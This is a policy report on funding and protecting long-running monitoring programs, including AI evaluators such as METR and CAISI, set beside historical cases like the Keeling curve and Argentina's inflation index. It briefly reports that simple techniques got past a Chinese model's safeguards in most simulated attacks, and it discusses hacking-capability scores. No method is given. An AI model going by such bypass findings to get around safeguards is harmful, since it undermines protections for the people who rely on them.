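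New methods can replace part of an old program for much less money. Pardo and Kilmer estimate that testing the sewage of 100 towns twice a week would cost about $1 million a year, a tenth of ADAM's budget. Sewage tests can show that fentanyl has reached a city, which ADAM's urine panel probably could not, but they can't show how many people use a drug or what they paid for it. Whether sewage testing is a good replacement depends on which of these facts decision-makers need.

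### Reading silence

When data are missing, people sometimes mistake the lack of reports for evidence that nothing dangerous is happening. The kratom review avoids this mistake. The Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN) had no reports of kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, but its data ended in 2011, so the review concludes only that the network had detected no problems before 2012.

How much a lack of reports should reassure an official depends on whether monitoring was running. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new drug is spreading, and a 90% chance that a hospital network would detect it if it were. If the network is running and reports nothing, the chance that the drug is spreading falls to about 4%. If the network has closed, there would be no reports in either case, so the chance stays at 30%. An official who has received no reports and thinks the network is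 equally likely to be running or closed should put the chance at about 19%.

In August 2026 METR's chart had no time horizon for GPT-5.5. Inferring from the missing point that the model was weak would have been a mistake. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score of the four models in CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it solved 71% of the hacking tasks, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6.

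The opposite mistake is to assume that somebody is hiding a bad result. The CDC normally updates its national count of overdose deaths once a month, on a date specialists know in advance. It published no updates in October, November or December 2025, and resumed in January. Brookings lists layoffs, the government shutdown and a deliberate choice as possible causes, and says it can't be certain which applied. The shutdown, which ended in mid-November, also stopped the inflation survey, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about motives from the first missed update. The missed December update is harder to explain by the shutdown alone, though a backlog would be enough to account for it.

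Suspicion is more reasonable when an office stops work on one subject and continues the rest, as with the CDC's paused vaccine databases, though even that doesn't prove a motive. An announced closure is less suspicious. SAMHSA's *Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN)* states that the agency ended the data collection in 2025 to match its own and the administration's priorities, and that the old reports will stay online. Critics can object to that decision, but it gives them no reason to think the agency is withholding unpublished results.

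Wrongly accusing an office of concealing bad news also does harm. Users who believe the accusation may distrust the office's figures after publication resumes, and a series compiled honestly throughout can lose its influence on the decisions it was meant to inform.

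## Protecting a program against loss of funding

### Why monitoring is easy to cut

Funders mostly pay for new work. A grant application usually has to promise a finding or a tool by a certain date, and repeating last year's measurement doesn't produce either one. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI to develop tests of AI manipulation for the EU's AI Office, and a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force on the same subject. Both projects look useful, but someone will have to repeat the tests after the six months are up, which a six-month grant doesn't pay for.

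The damage from a funding cut also appears late. A gap of a few months barely affects the estimated trend if growth stays steady and the method doesn't change. An official who stops a program sees a saving in this year's budget and no obvious harm, and may well have left by the time anyone needs the missing data.

Free data bring in no income, however many people use them. In his January 2026 appeal, McGregor writes that the AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and that in November alone it sent out enough data to copy the whole collection nearly 80,000 times. In December the traffic exceeded the servers' free capacity and hosting costs jumped. Meanwhile, other companies were buying advertisements on Google searches for the database's address.

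McGregor writes, "We do not believe philanthropic funds are well-suited to project maintenance," and invites donors to correct him. He hopes for steady funding from firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services, and has started a one-year trial with a few of them, led by Trustible.ai. The sponsors get a say in how the database develops, early access to its data and a link to its brand. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-testing organisation UL, also helps in kind by taking on development of the database's code, according to its *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*.

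### The finances of METR, CAISI and Epoch AI

McGregor's doubt fits METR less well, because donors have recently given METR more money than it can easily spend.

| | METR | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors | US taxpayers, through Congress |
| Latest yearly figure | $8.2 million spent in 2024 | About $15 million available in fiscal 2026 |
| Newest money | About $71 million in commitments, raised in six months | $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
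| Main weakness | Donors may not renew | Congress decides every year |

METR's 2024 tax filing, on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, records $13.6 million in income, almost all from donations. METR ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million, METR's share of a $38 million joint project with RAND. METR reported the $71 million in August 2026.

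METR's $71 million in commitments will not last as long as the 2024 accounts suggest, because its staff has grown. METR had 30 people in April 2026, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), and 35 by August. If it spent $600,000 a year per person, including computing and the contractors who time the tasks, the $71 million would last 35 people a little over three years. The money is also only promised, and donors may pay it in stages.

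METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule on employees used to be looser. Its head, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from such employees, apart from senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR still depends on the companies for access to their models and for large amounts of free computing. If a company withdrew these, METR's income would not fall, but part of the series could stop or become much more expensive.

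CAISI received $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP estimates the center's budget at $15 million a year by adding a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. About a third of that budget therefore came from a loan that lasted only until the end of September 2026.

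Policymakers in Washington seem to agree that $10 million is not enough for the center. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte provides $20 million a year, though he told a hearing in July that the center would need closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. IFP estimates that a limited center would cost $26 million and that one able to do all the work set out for it in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million.

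In IFP's breakdown, monitoring appears to be a fairly small part of the cost. Running evaluations and watching the field would cost $13.7 million in the $84 million version, before shared costs such as management and computing, while developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million. If Congress were unwilling to pay for the full center, it could still protect the center's repeated measurements.

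Epoch AI looks more secure than either, but nearly all its donations come from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more since 2022. Those with a stated amount total about $50 million, and 96% of that came from Coefficient. The latest grant, in October 2026, was $22.7 million. Coefficient had also given $2.74 million that March for a public tracker of data centers, which gives some idea of what a new series on computing power costs.

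Epoch AI does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that gains on these shares would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge against being overwhelmed by an AI boom, but in a slump the shares would lose value just as AI companies had less to spend on outside research.

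Donors to AI monitoring are increasingly exposed to the valuations of AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. METR's funding rule would keep it from accepting some of this money directly.

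### Four programs that lost their funding

Charles Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in March 1958. In early 1964 federal budget cuts stopped the work, and the record has no monthly averages for February, March or April of that year. The National Science Foundation then provided some money, and Keeling's group resumed with the same instrument.

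The break did little harm. Carbon dioxide was rising by less than one part per million a year, and its seasonal swing of about six parts per million repeated reliably, so analysts could estimate the three missing months from the years on either side. A three-month gap in AI monitoring data today would hide much more.

The program risked losing its funding several more times. Keeling recalled in a 1998 memoir that officials at the foundation came to see the measurements as routine monitoring, which they didn't think was their job to fund. In 1974 the federal agency NOAA started its own measurements on the mountain, and the two records have overlapped since. Four decades later the Keeling curve was among the most famous graphs in science, but the Scripps program ran short again and needed a private gift of $500,000 over five years from Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

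Merchant ships tow the Continuous Plankton Recorder, a metal box that collects plankton on a moving band of silk. The survey that uses it has run in the North Atlantic and North Sea since 1931. In the late 1980s its British government funder decided to stop supporting it. Funders from several countries stepped in, and a new charity took the survey over around 1990. The ships' crews had always towed the recorders for free, which kept the cost of the rescue down.

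Later research showed what would have been lost through the closure. In 2002 researchers used the survey to show that warm-water plankton in the north-east Atlantic had moved more than ten degrees of latitude northward in about 40 years. In 2004 another team found more plastic fibres in stored samples from the 1980s and 1990s than in those from the 1960s and 1970s. Nobody had collected the samples to look for plastic. But the survey did little or no sampling off eastern Canada from around the end of the 1970s until 1991, so it has almost no data from there for the years when the Newfoundland cod stock was collapsing.

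About 70 moored buoys in the tropical Pacific, most of them American, measure wind at the surface and water temperature down to several hundred metres. Their data helps forecasters predict El Niño, the periodic warming that disturbs weather around the world. The buoys need regular repairs at sea. In 2012 NOAA retired the ship that did most of this work and chartered other vessels, cutting the budget from around ten million dollars a year to a few million. The share of data returned by the American buoys gradually fell from more than 80% to about 40% by early 2014.

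NOAA then paid for more ship time, and most of the array was working again within about a year. In the spring of 2014, forecasters had expected a strong El Niño that year, but none developed until 2015. The missing buoys may not have caused the forecasting error, since satellites and drifting floats were still observing the same ocean, and forecasts made in spring are often wrong. The episode shows that a program can keep its name, staff and website and still lose half its data because of one saving on shared equipment.

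The Demographic and Health Surveys lost their main funder all at once in early 2025, when the US government ended the contract as it dismantled its foreign aid agency. Since 1984 the US had paid tens of millions of dollars a year for household surveys on subjects such as child deaths, vaccination and nutrition, and the program had carried out more than 400 of them in some 90 countries. The Gates Foundation provided interim money to finish several surveys that were under way, but that money does not replace the program.

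Most of the loss is still to come. A country typically has such a survey about every five years, so a country that misses one may go ten years without new figures. Some of the results can be recovered later. Interviewers ask women for the dates of all their children's births and deaths, so researchers can use a 2030 survey to estimate child mortality in 2025, but not how many toddlers were malnourished that year. UNICEF runs similar surveys, which will cover part of the gap in some countries.

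### What a restart costs

The Mauna Loa restart was quick because the people who knew how to do the work were still there. An AI program that closes for a year is unlikely to keep its experienced staff. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still can't fill its posts, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Barnes told the reporter that METR can raise the money it needs but is limited by the shortage of qualified people. She had earlier written that fundraising was also holding back recruitment, so money seems to have become less of a constraint. METR's president, Chris Painter, says it pays close to what the AI companies do but doesn't offer shares. Staff who leave during a closure will easily find work, and many may not come back.

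Government has even more trouble competing for experts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead.

Suppose a program with five such employees and a budget of $2 million closes for 12 months. If it then needs six months to hire a new team and three to train it, the gap lasts 21 months. In a series that doubles every four months, capability grows eightfold in 12 months and about 38-fold in 21. Paying the five new employees during training costs roughly $440,000, more than a fifth of the money saved by closing. Keeping two of the original five throughout would have cost $700,000, and they could have tested at least some of the models.

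Contacts take time to rebuild too. METR has arranged access with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and each company had to trust METR's staff with unreleased models. The plankton survey needed ship operators willing to tow its equipment, and the household surveys depend on national statistics offices with trained interviewers. These arrangements depend largely on people who know whom to call, so a new director with the same budget and the old files would still have to rebuild many of the relationships.

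Some of the skill, such as elicitation, is hard to write down because it depends on judgment about which tools suit a model and when the model has failed for a trivial reason. A less experienced team may get a lower score from the same model, so the series would show a false slowdown at the restart. Running the old test on a few old models would reveal the problem but wouldn't fix it.

### Ways to pay for monitoring

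An endowment protects best against a change of mind by any one government or donor. Once donors hand over the money, they have no influence beyond the conditions in the founding documents. If a fund earns 4% a year after inflation, a program can spend 4% of it every year indefinitely, so spending $2 million a year requires $50 million. METR's entire $71 million would support $2.8 million a year, about a third of what it spent in 2024.

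AI tests get more expensive as models take on longer tasks. If a program's yearly cost started at $2 million and grew 15% faster than inflation, a $50 million endowment would last about 13 years. An endowment therefore suits an incident database, whose costs are mainly editors and servers, better than a series of capability tests. Most programs should first build a reserve equal to one year's costs, $2 million in this example, which would give the staff time to look for another funder.

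Having several funders protects a program only if they are unlikely to withdraw together. Suppose four funders each pay a quarter of the budget, each has a 10% chance of dropping out in a given year, and the most important work can continue on half the money. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing three or more in one year is about 0.4%. If half of each funder's risk instead comes from a slump in AI shares that would make all four withdraw at once, the chance rises to about 5%, and adding more funders exposed to the same slump would hardly lower it. A program that depends on AI fortunes should look for at least one funder whose money comes from somewhere else.

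A program's donors also affect its reputation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much AI safety work. Having varied donors makes that criticism harder to sustain, and METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation.

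Sponsors can keep a program running when governments and charities both cut their budgets, but they expect something in return. The compliance firms that McGregor is seeking as sponsors sell protection against AI incidents, so they would benefit from a database that makes incidents look common and their specialty look urgent. With a say in its development, they could influence which categories the editors add or drop. McGregor could limit this risk by giving sponsors no control over the rules for counting incidents and by publishing every change to those rules.

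Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, with set standards for who counts as an independent assessor. Pooling the money weakens each company's influence over the people who test its models. Because the scheme is voluntary, companies could still stop paying.

A compulsory levy would remove that option. The sum would be small for the companies. IFP puts the cost of a fully equipped CAISI at $84 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A levy could also grow with the industry, as the cost of testing does. American drug regulation has worked partly this way since 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies for reviewing new drugs. The fees help reviews continue through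 government shutdowns. But Congress has to renew them every five years, after the agency negotiates its goals with the industry, so drug companies get a regular chance to influence their regulator.

Government contracts can continue through a slump in donations, but they can end for other reasons, such as a shutdown or a change of priorities. The household surveys show the risk of relying on one contract for nearly all funding. METR's contract with the European AI Office provides only a small part of METR's income, so losing it would do little damage. The agency that pays usually decides what to measure and may not publish the results.

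The six companies that signed the White House accord will instead hire outside auditors themselves by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This will bring money into the field quickly, but an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign auditors to companies. An auditor could then lose a developer's goodwill without losing work. But because the fees are optional, developers could leave if they collectively disliked the results, so the clearinghouse would have to keep them satisfied.

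The proposal is also about audits, which examine one company's system at a time. Such a fee would not require anyone to run the same test on every model year after year. The clearinghouse could produce a series of comparable results by requiring every auditor to include a short common test and spending part of the fees on maintaining it.

| Source of money | Cut it survives | What could end it | Who gains influence |
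|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Any later withdrawal by a donor or government | Costs that outgrow the fund | The founding donor, through the conditions |
| Several unrelated funders | Loss of one or two | A shock that hits them all | Each funder, a little |
| Sponsors | Cuts to public and charitable budgets | A bad year in the sponsors' business | The sponsors |
| Compulsory levy | A slump in donations, and shutdowns if the law allows | Repeal or failure to renew | The industry, at each renewal |
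| Government contract | A slump in donations | Shutdown, cancellation or new priorities | The agency that pays |
| Opt-in clearinghouse | One developer's anger at one auditor | Developers leaving together | The clearinghouse, and developers who threaten to leave |

Incident databases have modest, fairly steady costs, so they could reasonably aim for a reserve, a few sponsors and eventually an endowment. Capability tests need income that rises with their costs, and a levy is the only option here designed to provide that. Until a legislature passes one, unrelated donors and a small government contract are probably the best funding that a group like METR can get.

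### Choosing a minimum program

Even a well-funded program should decide in advance what it would keep after a cut. The obvious candidates are measurements that inform a decision and that nobody can make later, and the staff have to weigh both criteria against cost.

Suppose a program runs four series for $3 million a year and expects to lose a third of its budget. The staff give each series a score out of ten for its value to decisions due this year (D), which a late result can't help, and another for the value of the record to later decisions (R). They also estimate the share of the record that would be lost for good if they stopped for a year (u). The loss from stopping is then

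loss = D + u × R

and dividing it by the yearly cost shows which series to keep first. The scores and costs below are invented.

| Series | Cost | D | R | u | Loss | Loss per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | $0.4 million | 1 | 6 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| Tests of closed models | $1.2 million | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Tests of open-weight models | $0.6 million | 4 | 6 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
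| Training compute | $0.8 million | 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

With $2 million, the program would first keep recording incidents, because the records are cheap to make and hard to recover later. Tests of closed models come second, because developers retire the models and safety decisions depend on the results. Together these cost $1.6 million, and the remaining $0.4 million covers two-thirds of the open-weight tests. The staff could test the strongest new open-weight models, which matter most to people defending computer systems, and save copies of the others to test later. The program would stop estimating training compute, but someone should keep saving company statements and news reports about large training runs, because web pages disappear.

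The ranking depends on guesses, so the staff should check how much each guess can change before the order does. If a search of old news could recover more than about 60% of the missed incidents' value, incidents would rank below the closed-model tests. If the closed-model tests were nearly saturated and their value to current decisions fell from 6 to 3, their score would drop to 5.8, below the open-weight tests. The compute series would stay last in both cases.

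A program can also use this calculation to decide what to ask a funder for. Keeping the top three series in full costs $2.2 million, so another $200,000 would save a third of the open-weight tests.

Shared costs can change the answer, as they did with the Pacific buoys and their ship. The two kinds of model test may use the same tasks, human timings and software. If $0.3 million of the open-weight budget pays for things the closed-model budget already covers, adding the open-weight tests costs only another $0.3 million, and all three series fit into $1.9 million. But a manager who drops the shared task suite to save money will lose both series of model tests.

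## Protecting a program against political interference

Unlike a budget cut, which stops the measurements, political interference often leaves the staff and tests in place but changes who leads the work or who may see the results. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, has experienced most forms of this interference since April 2026, while its budget stayed the same.

### CAISI in 2026

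In April the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the reported reason was that the administration disliked his former employer, Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced Burns. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that at about the same time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

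On 1 May CAISI published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A few days later the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Before the end of May, the department removed its description of these agreements from its website without explanation.

President Trump's 2 June order on AI and cybersecurity lets developers volunteer their models for government testing up to 30 days before wider release. It also tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency that protects critical infrastructure to build a classified test of hacking ability. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role. A week after the signing, the Wall Street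 Journal reported, based on unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

CAISI still published some reports during the pause. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint test of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute on 23 July. On 17 September it published an assessment of the hacking ability of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). All three models are Chinese, so officials may have relaxed the pause or exempted Chinese models from it.

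Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna called Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ouster in another. The committee deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and Khanna asked why the center had no permanent leader and had stopped reporting on Chinese propaganda.

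The White House finalised its framework for the voluntary tests in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

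A government-wide order to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" led to a rush at NASA to change its communications and digital systems, according to *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026). Under the same order, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October. Reuters reported that day that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked center officials to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent head, according to the same story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

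### What the public can still see

The Associated Press also wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, but that is too broad. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (24 November 2026) asks for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's performance at a task. However, NIST's list of the center's publications includes no assessment of any model after GLM-5.3.

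| Record | Latest public item | Does anything newer exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, all subjects | GLM-5.2, 17 July | Unknown |
| Chinese models, hacking only | GLM-5.3, 17 September | Unknown |
| American models before release | No separate report in 2026 | Yes, by Transformer's account in July |
| Chinese state narratives | Missing since the GLM-5.2 report | Unknown |
| Classified hacking tests | None | The June order requires them |
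| Framework for voluntary tests | None | Yes, finalised in August |
| Guidance for evaluators | Draft of 24 November | Still appearing |

The comparison across all subjects has stopped, at least in public, and the two later reports covered only hacking. For Kimi K3 there was a technical reason, because the way the developer hosted the model limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. The institutes estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so they gave it a wider margin of error than other models.

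Nobody outside the center can tell whether the hacking series has stopped too. By 5 December, 79 days had passed since the GLM-5.3 report, only slightly longer than the 77 days between the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 reports, so the center may be working on its next report.

The center kept testing American models out of public view. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in July that it was still testing the most advanced models, and it seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government restricted access to that model in June. Transformer judged that the results had little influence on the decision.

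CAISI's reports no longer include results on Chinese state narratives. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Its report on GLM-5.2 has sections on capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but none on narratives. The administration's own AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study this subject and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to publish nothing. If CAISI's staff have stopped testing models for these narratives, they can still test GLM-5.2 later, because anyone can download it.

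### The national-security argument

The officials behind the June pause worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed public assessment can show an attacker which model to choose and which safeguards are weak. Defenders of moving staff closer to the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

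In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let publication continue (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was necessary and argued that the NSA and CAISI could work together. He wrote that public results help researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Other critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry.

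The security argument is strong for the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard and for descriptions of unfixed flaws, which nobody outside government and the developer needs. It is weak for scores. ExploitBench, CAISI's main hacking benchmark, is public, so outsiders can run it on any model they can access. On 17 July, five weeks after the reported pause, CAISI itself published that Mythos Preview had scored 57% on it, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. Researchers outside government have published similar findings, including Anthropic's, who reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated attacks. Defenders could use that warning as well as attackers.

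Keeping a closed model's hacking ability secret also stops being useful once a downloadable model catches up, as GLM-5.2 did with Claude Opus 4.6 in about four months. The security argument doesn't apply to the missing results on propaganda, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a chatbot repeats party slogans.

### Lost results and secret results

If a test is never run, there is no data to recover, but a classified result still exists. Officials with clearance can use it to fit a trend, check whether a model has passed a threshold, and brief members of Congress who have access. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments. Journalists, outside analysts, and the people who defend hospitals and water companies get nothing unless the director or a later government releases the figures, which would fully restore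 the public series.

Declassification may come too late to matter. Under the 2009 presidential order on classified information, secrets without an earlier natural expiry date stay classified for ten years by default, and most of the rest for 25. A capability that doubles every four months grows about a billionfold in ten years.

Secret records can also lose continuity. If the NSA and its partners build new tests and never run them on models that CAISI has already scored, even officials with full clearance won't know the offset between the old series and the new one. The agencies can easily prevent this by running the new tests on the old models while those models still run. Few people see classified work, so few can find mistakes in it.

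The June pause appears to have been an instruction to stop publishing, not a decision to classify. The difference matters because classification has rules. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and it lets outsiders request a review. Classification also expires, but an unclassified report can be withheld with no set end date. Outsiders can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the dispute over the testing framework shows how slow and uncertain that can be.

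### A founding law

A Commerce Secretary established CAISI, and a later one could close it. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, FedScoop reported. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The wording of these bills matters a great deal. Another one, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), would establish the center for six years and allow it to evaluate AI capabilities "over time". The center would report its budget, goals and priorities to Congress each year, but would not have to publish any test results. NIST's director would run it or choose someone else to, which is roughly the arrangement that followed Fall's resignation.

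Two of Lieu's provisions would help a little. Agencies could not use information that a company shares with the center to regulate that company, so developers would have less reason to withhold their models from the center. Staff could also report breaches of scientific-integrity rules confidentially. Those rules go back to a 2007 law meant to prevent the suppression of federal scientists' findings, so an employee whose report was shelved for political reasons would have grounds for complaint, although the complaint itself would not make the report public.

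Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center out of NIST, or out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety testing. Transformer lists the departments of Energy, War and State as candidates. All three also answer to the president, so the move would protect the center from commercial pressure more than from the White House. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority.

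A founding law would have ruled out a quiet closure of CAISI in 2026, and Lieu's text would have fixed its official name. Such a law would not have prevented the dismissal of Burns or the June pause. Even a fixed term of office gives limited protection. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term by law, yet President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer on 1 August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report.

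### A publication calendar

The next jobs report still came out on schedule on 5 September 2025. Career staff compile the figures, and because the bureau announces its release dates long in advance, a missing report would have been obvious within minutes.

An AI tester can't set dates for models that nobody has announced, but it could promise to update its comparison across all subjects every quarter and to publish an assessment within, say, 35 days of any release that meets a stated criterion. CAISI has shown it can work at this speed. It published assessments of GLM-5.2 after 31 days, GLM-5.3 after 34 and, with British help, Kimi K3 after seven.

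If an update had been due on 30 September, outsiders would have known by 1 October that the overall comparison had stopped, and they could have asked about it then instead of counting days in December. A calendar should also list the contents of each release. Readers would then have seen that CAISI's results on state narratives were missing from the July report, and somebody would have had to explain why.

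A fixed publication calendar lets outsiders see when a report is overdue, where silence would otherwise be ambiguous. It also protects honest staff from accusations that they chose a convenient week for bad news. But it can't make an official publish, and an office under pressure could issue an empty update on time.

### Rules for withholding results

Sometimes officials will have a good reason to hold a result back. A rule could let them do it under four conditions.

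- A named official signs the decision and gives a written reason.
- The center announces, within a week, that it is withholding a result and for which model.
- The decision expires after 90 days.
- An extension needs a new reason and a report to the congressional committees that oversee the center.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies ninety days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A public warning after ninety days would also give defenders about a month's notice, since a downloadable model took four months to match Opus 4.6 at hacking.

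Under such a rule, the June pause would have ended in early September unless somebody had signed an extension. Officials could still have broken the rule, but a court can enforce a date more easily than a general duty to be open, and a judge would not need to understand the tests. Neither H.R. 9363, judging by its coverage, nor Lieu's bill seems to contain a similar rule, though it would take only a paragraph to write.

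Public summaries of classified tests would cover results that have to stay secret for longer. Even coarse summaries could let the public follow the pace of progress without revealing any model's exact score. Suppose the government published only a fourfold band for each model's time horizon, such as 4 to 16 hours or 16 to 64 hours. A fourfold band is two doublings wide, so placing a model in it adds a typical error of 2/√12, or about 0.58 doublings. Combined with the ordinary scatter of half a doubling, the total is 0.76. In the earlier example of monthly results over two years with a true doubling time of four months, the 95% range would widen only from between 3.6 and 4.5 months to between 3.4 and 4.9.

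The bands would have to stay the same from year to year, and the summary would have to include every model tested. Officials who could leave models out would be tempted to drop the alarming ones. Summaries would have helped CAISI's record of American models the most. NIST's list includes no assessment devoted to an American model since the center's joint tests with the British in 2024, before it became CAISI.

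### A second operator abroad

Other institutes provided the protection that demonstrably worked in 2026. The British institute put its name to the Kimi K3 test six weeks after the reported pause. It also ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once the parameters were public. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Someone interested only in the hacking ability of Chinese models has therefore lost fairly little.

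A foreign institute can test American models before release only with the developer's cooperation and the American government's tolerance. The British institute has done so successfully so far. Transformer notes that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. In June, however, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, which, taken literally, would include British testers. Access later resumed, but the episode shows that one decision in Washington could interrupt both the American and British records of the strongest models in the same week.

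A foreign series also cannot directly replace a domestic one. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint report six days later gave 24%. The difference is small and may come from the set-up, but the two institutes should measure such differences on shared models while both still publish. The foreign tests covered hacking, so they did not replace the missing results on state narratives either.

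### Argentina's price index, 2007 to 2015

Argentina had a much worse case of interference, in which the government published false figures instead of withholding them. In early 2007 it replaced the official in charge of consumer prices at the national statistics institute, INDEC. Reported inflation soon fell far below what private economists and shoppers observed.

Alberto Cavallo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, began using software to collect prices from supermarket websites every day. His 2013 study found that online prices in Argentina rose by about 20% a year from October 2007 to March 2011, against roughly 8% in the official index. The same method closely matched the official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. This made the Argentine result hard to dismiss, because it showed that the method worked where the official index was sound. An outside AI evaluator can gain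 the same credibility by matching an official program's results while both are running normally.

In 2011 the government fined private economists who published their own estimates, and opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began announcing an average of those estimates each month. *The Economist* stopped printing the official figures in 2012, and the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013. After a change of government in December 2015, INDEC suspended the index and started a new one in mid-2016. The agency advises users to treat its figures from January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations.

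The outside records preserved the approximate pace of inflation, which economists needed to work out whether wages and output had really grown. But the records had no legal force. The government paid holders of inflation-linked bonds according to the official index, so the false figures cost bondholders money even though better ones were widely known. Online supermarket prices also couldn't replace data on rents, many services or prices in the provinces, which nobody could collect later.

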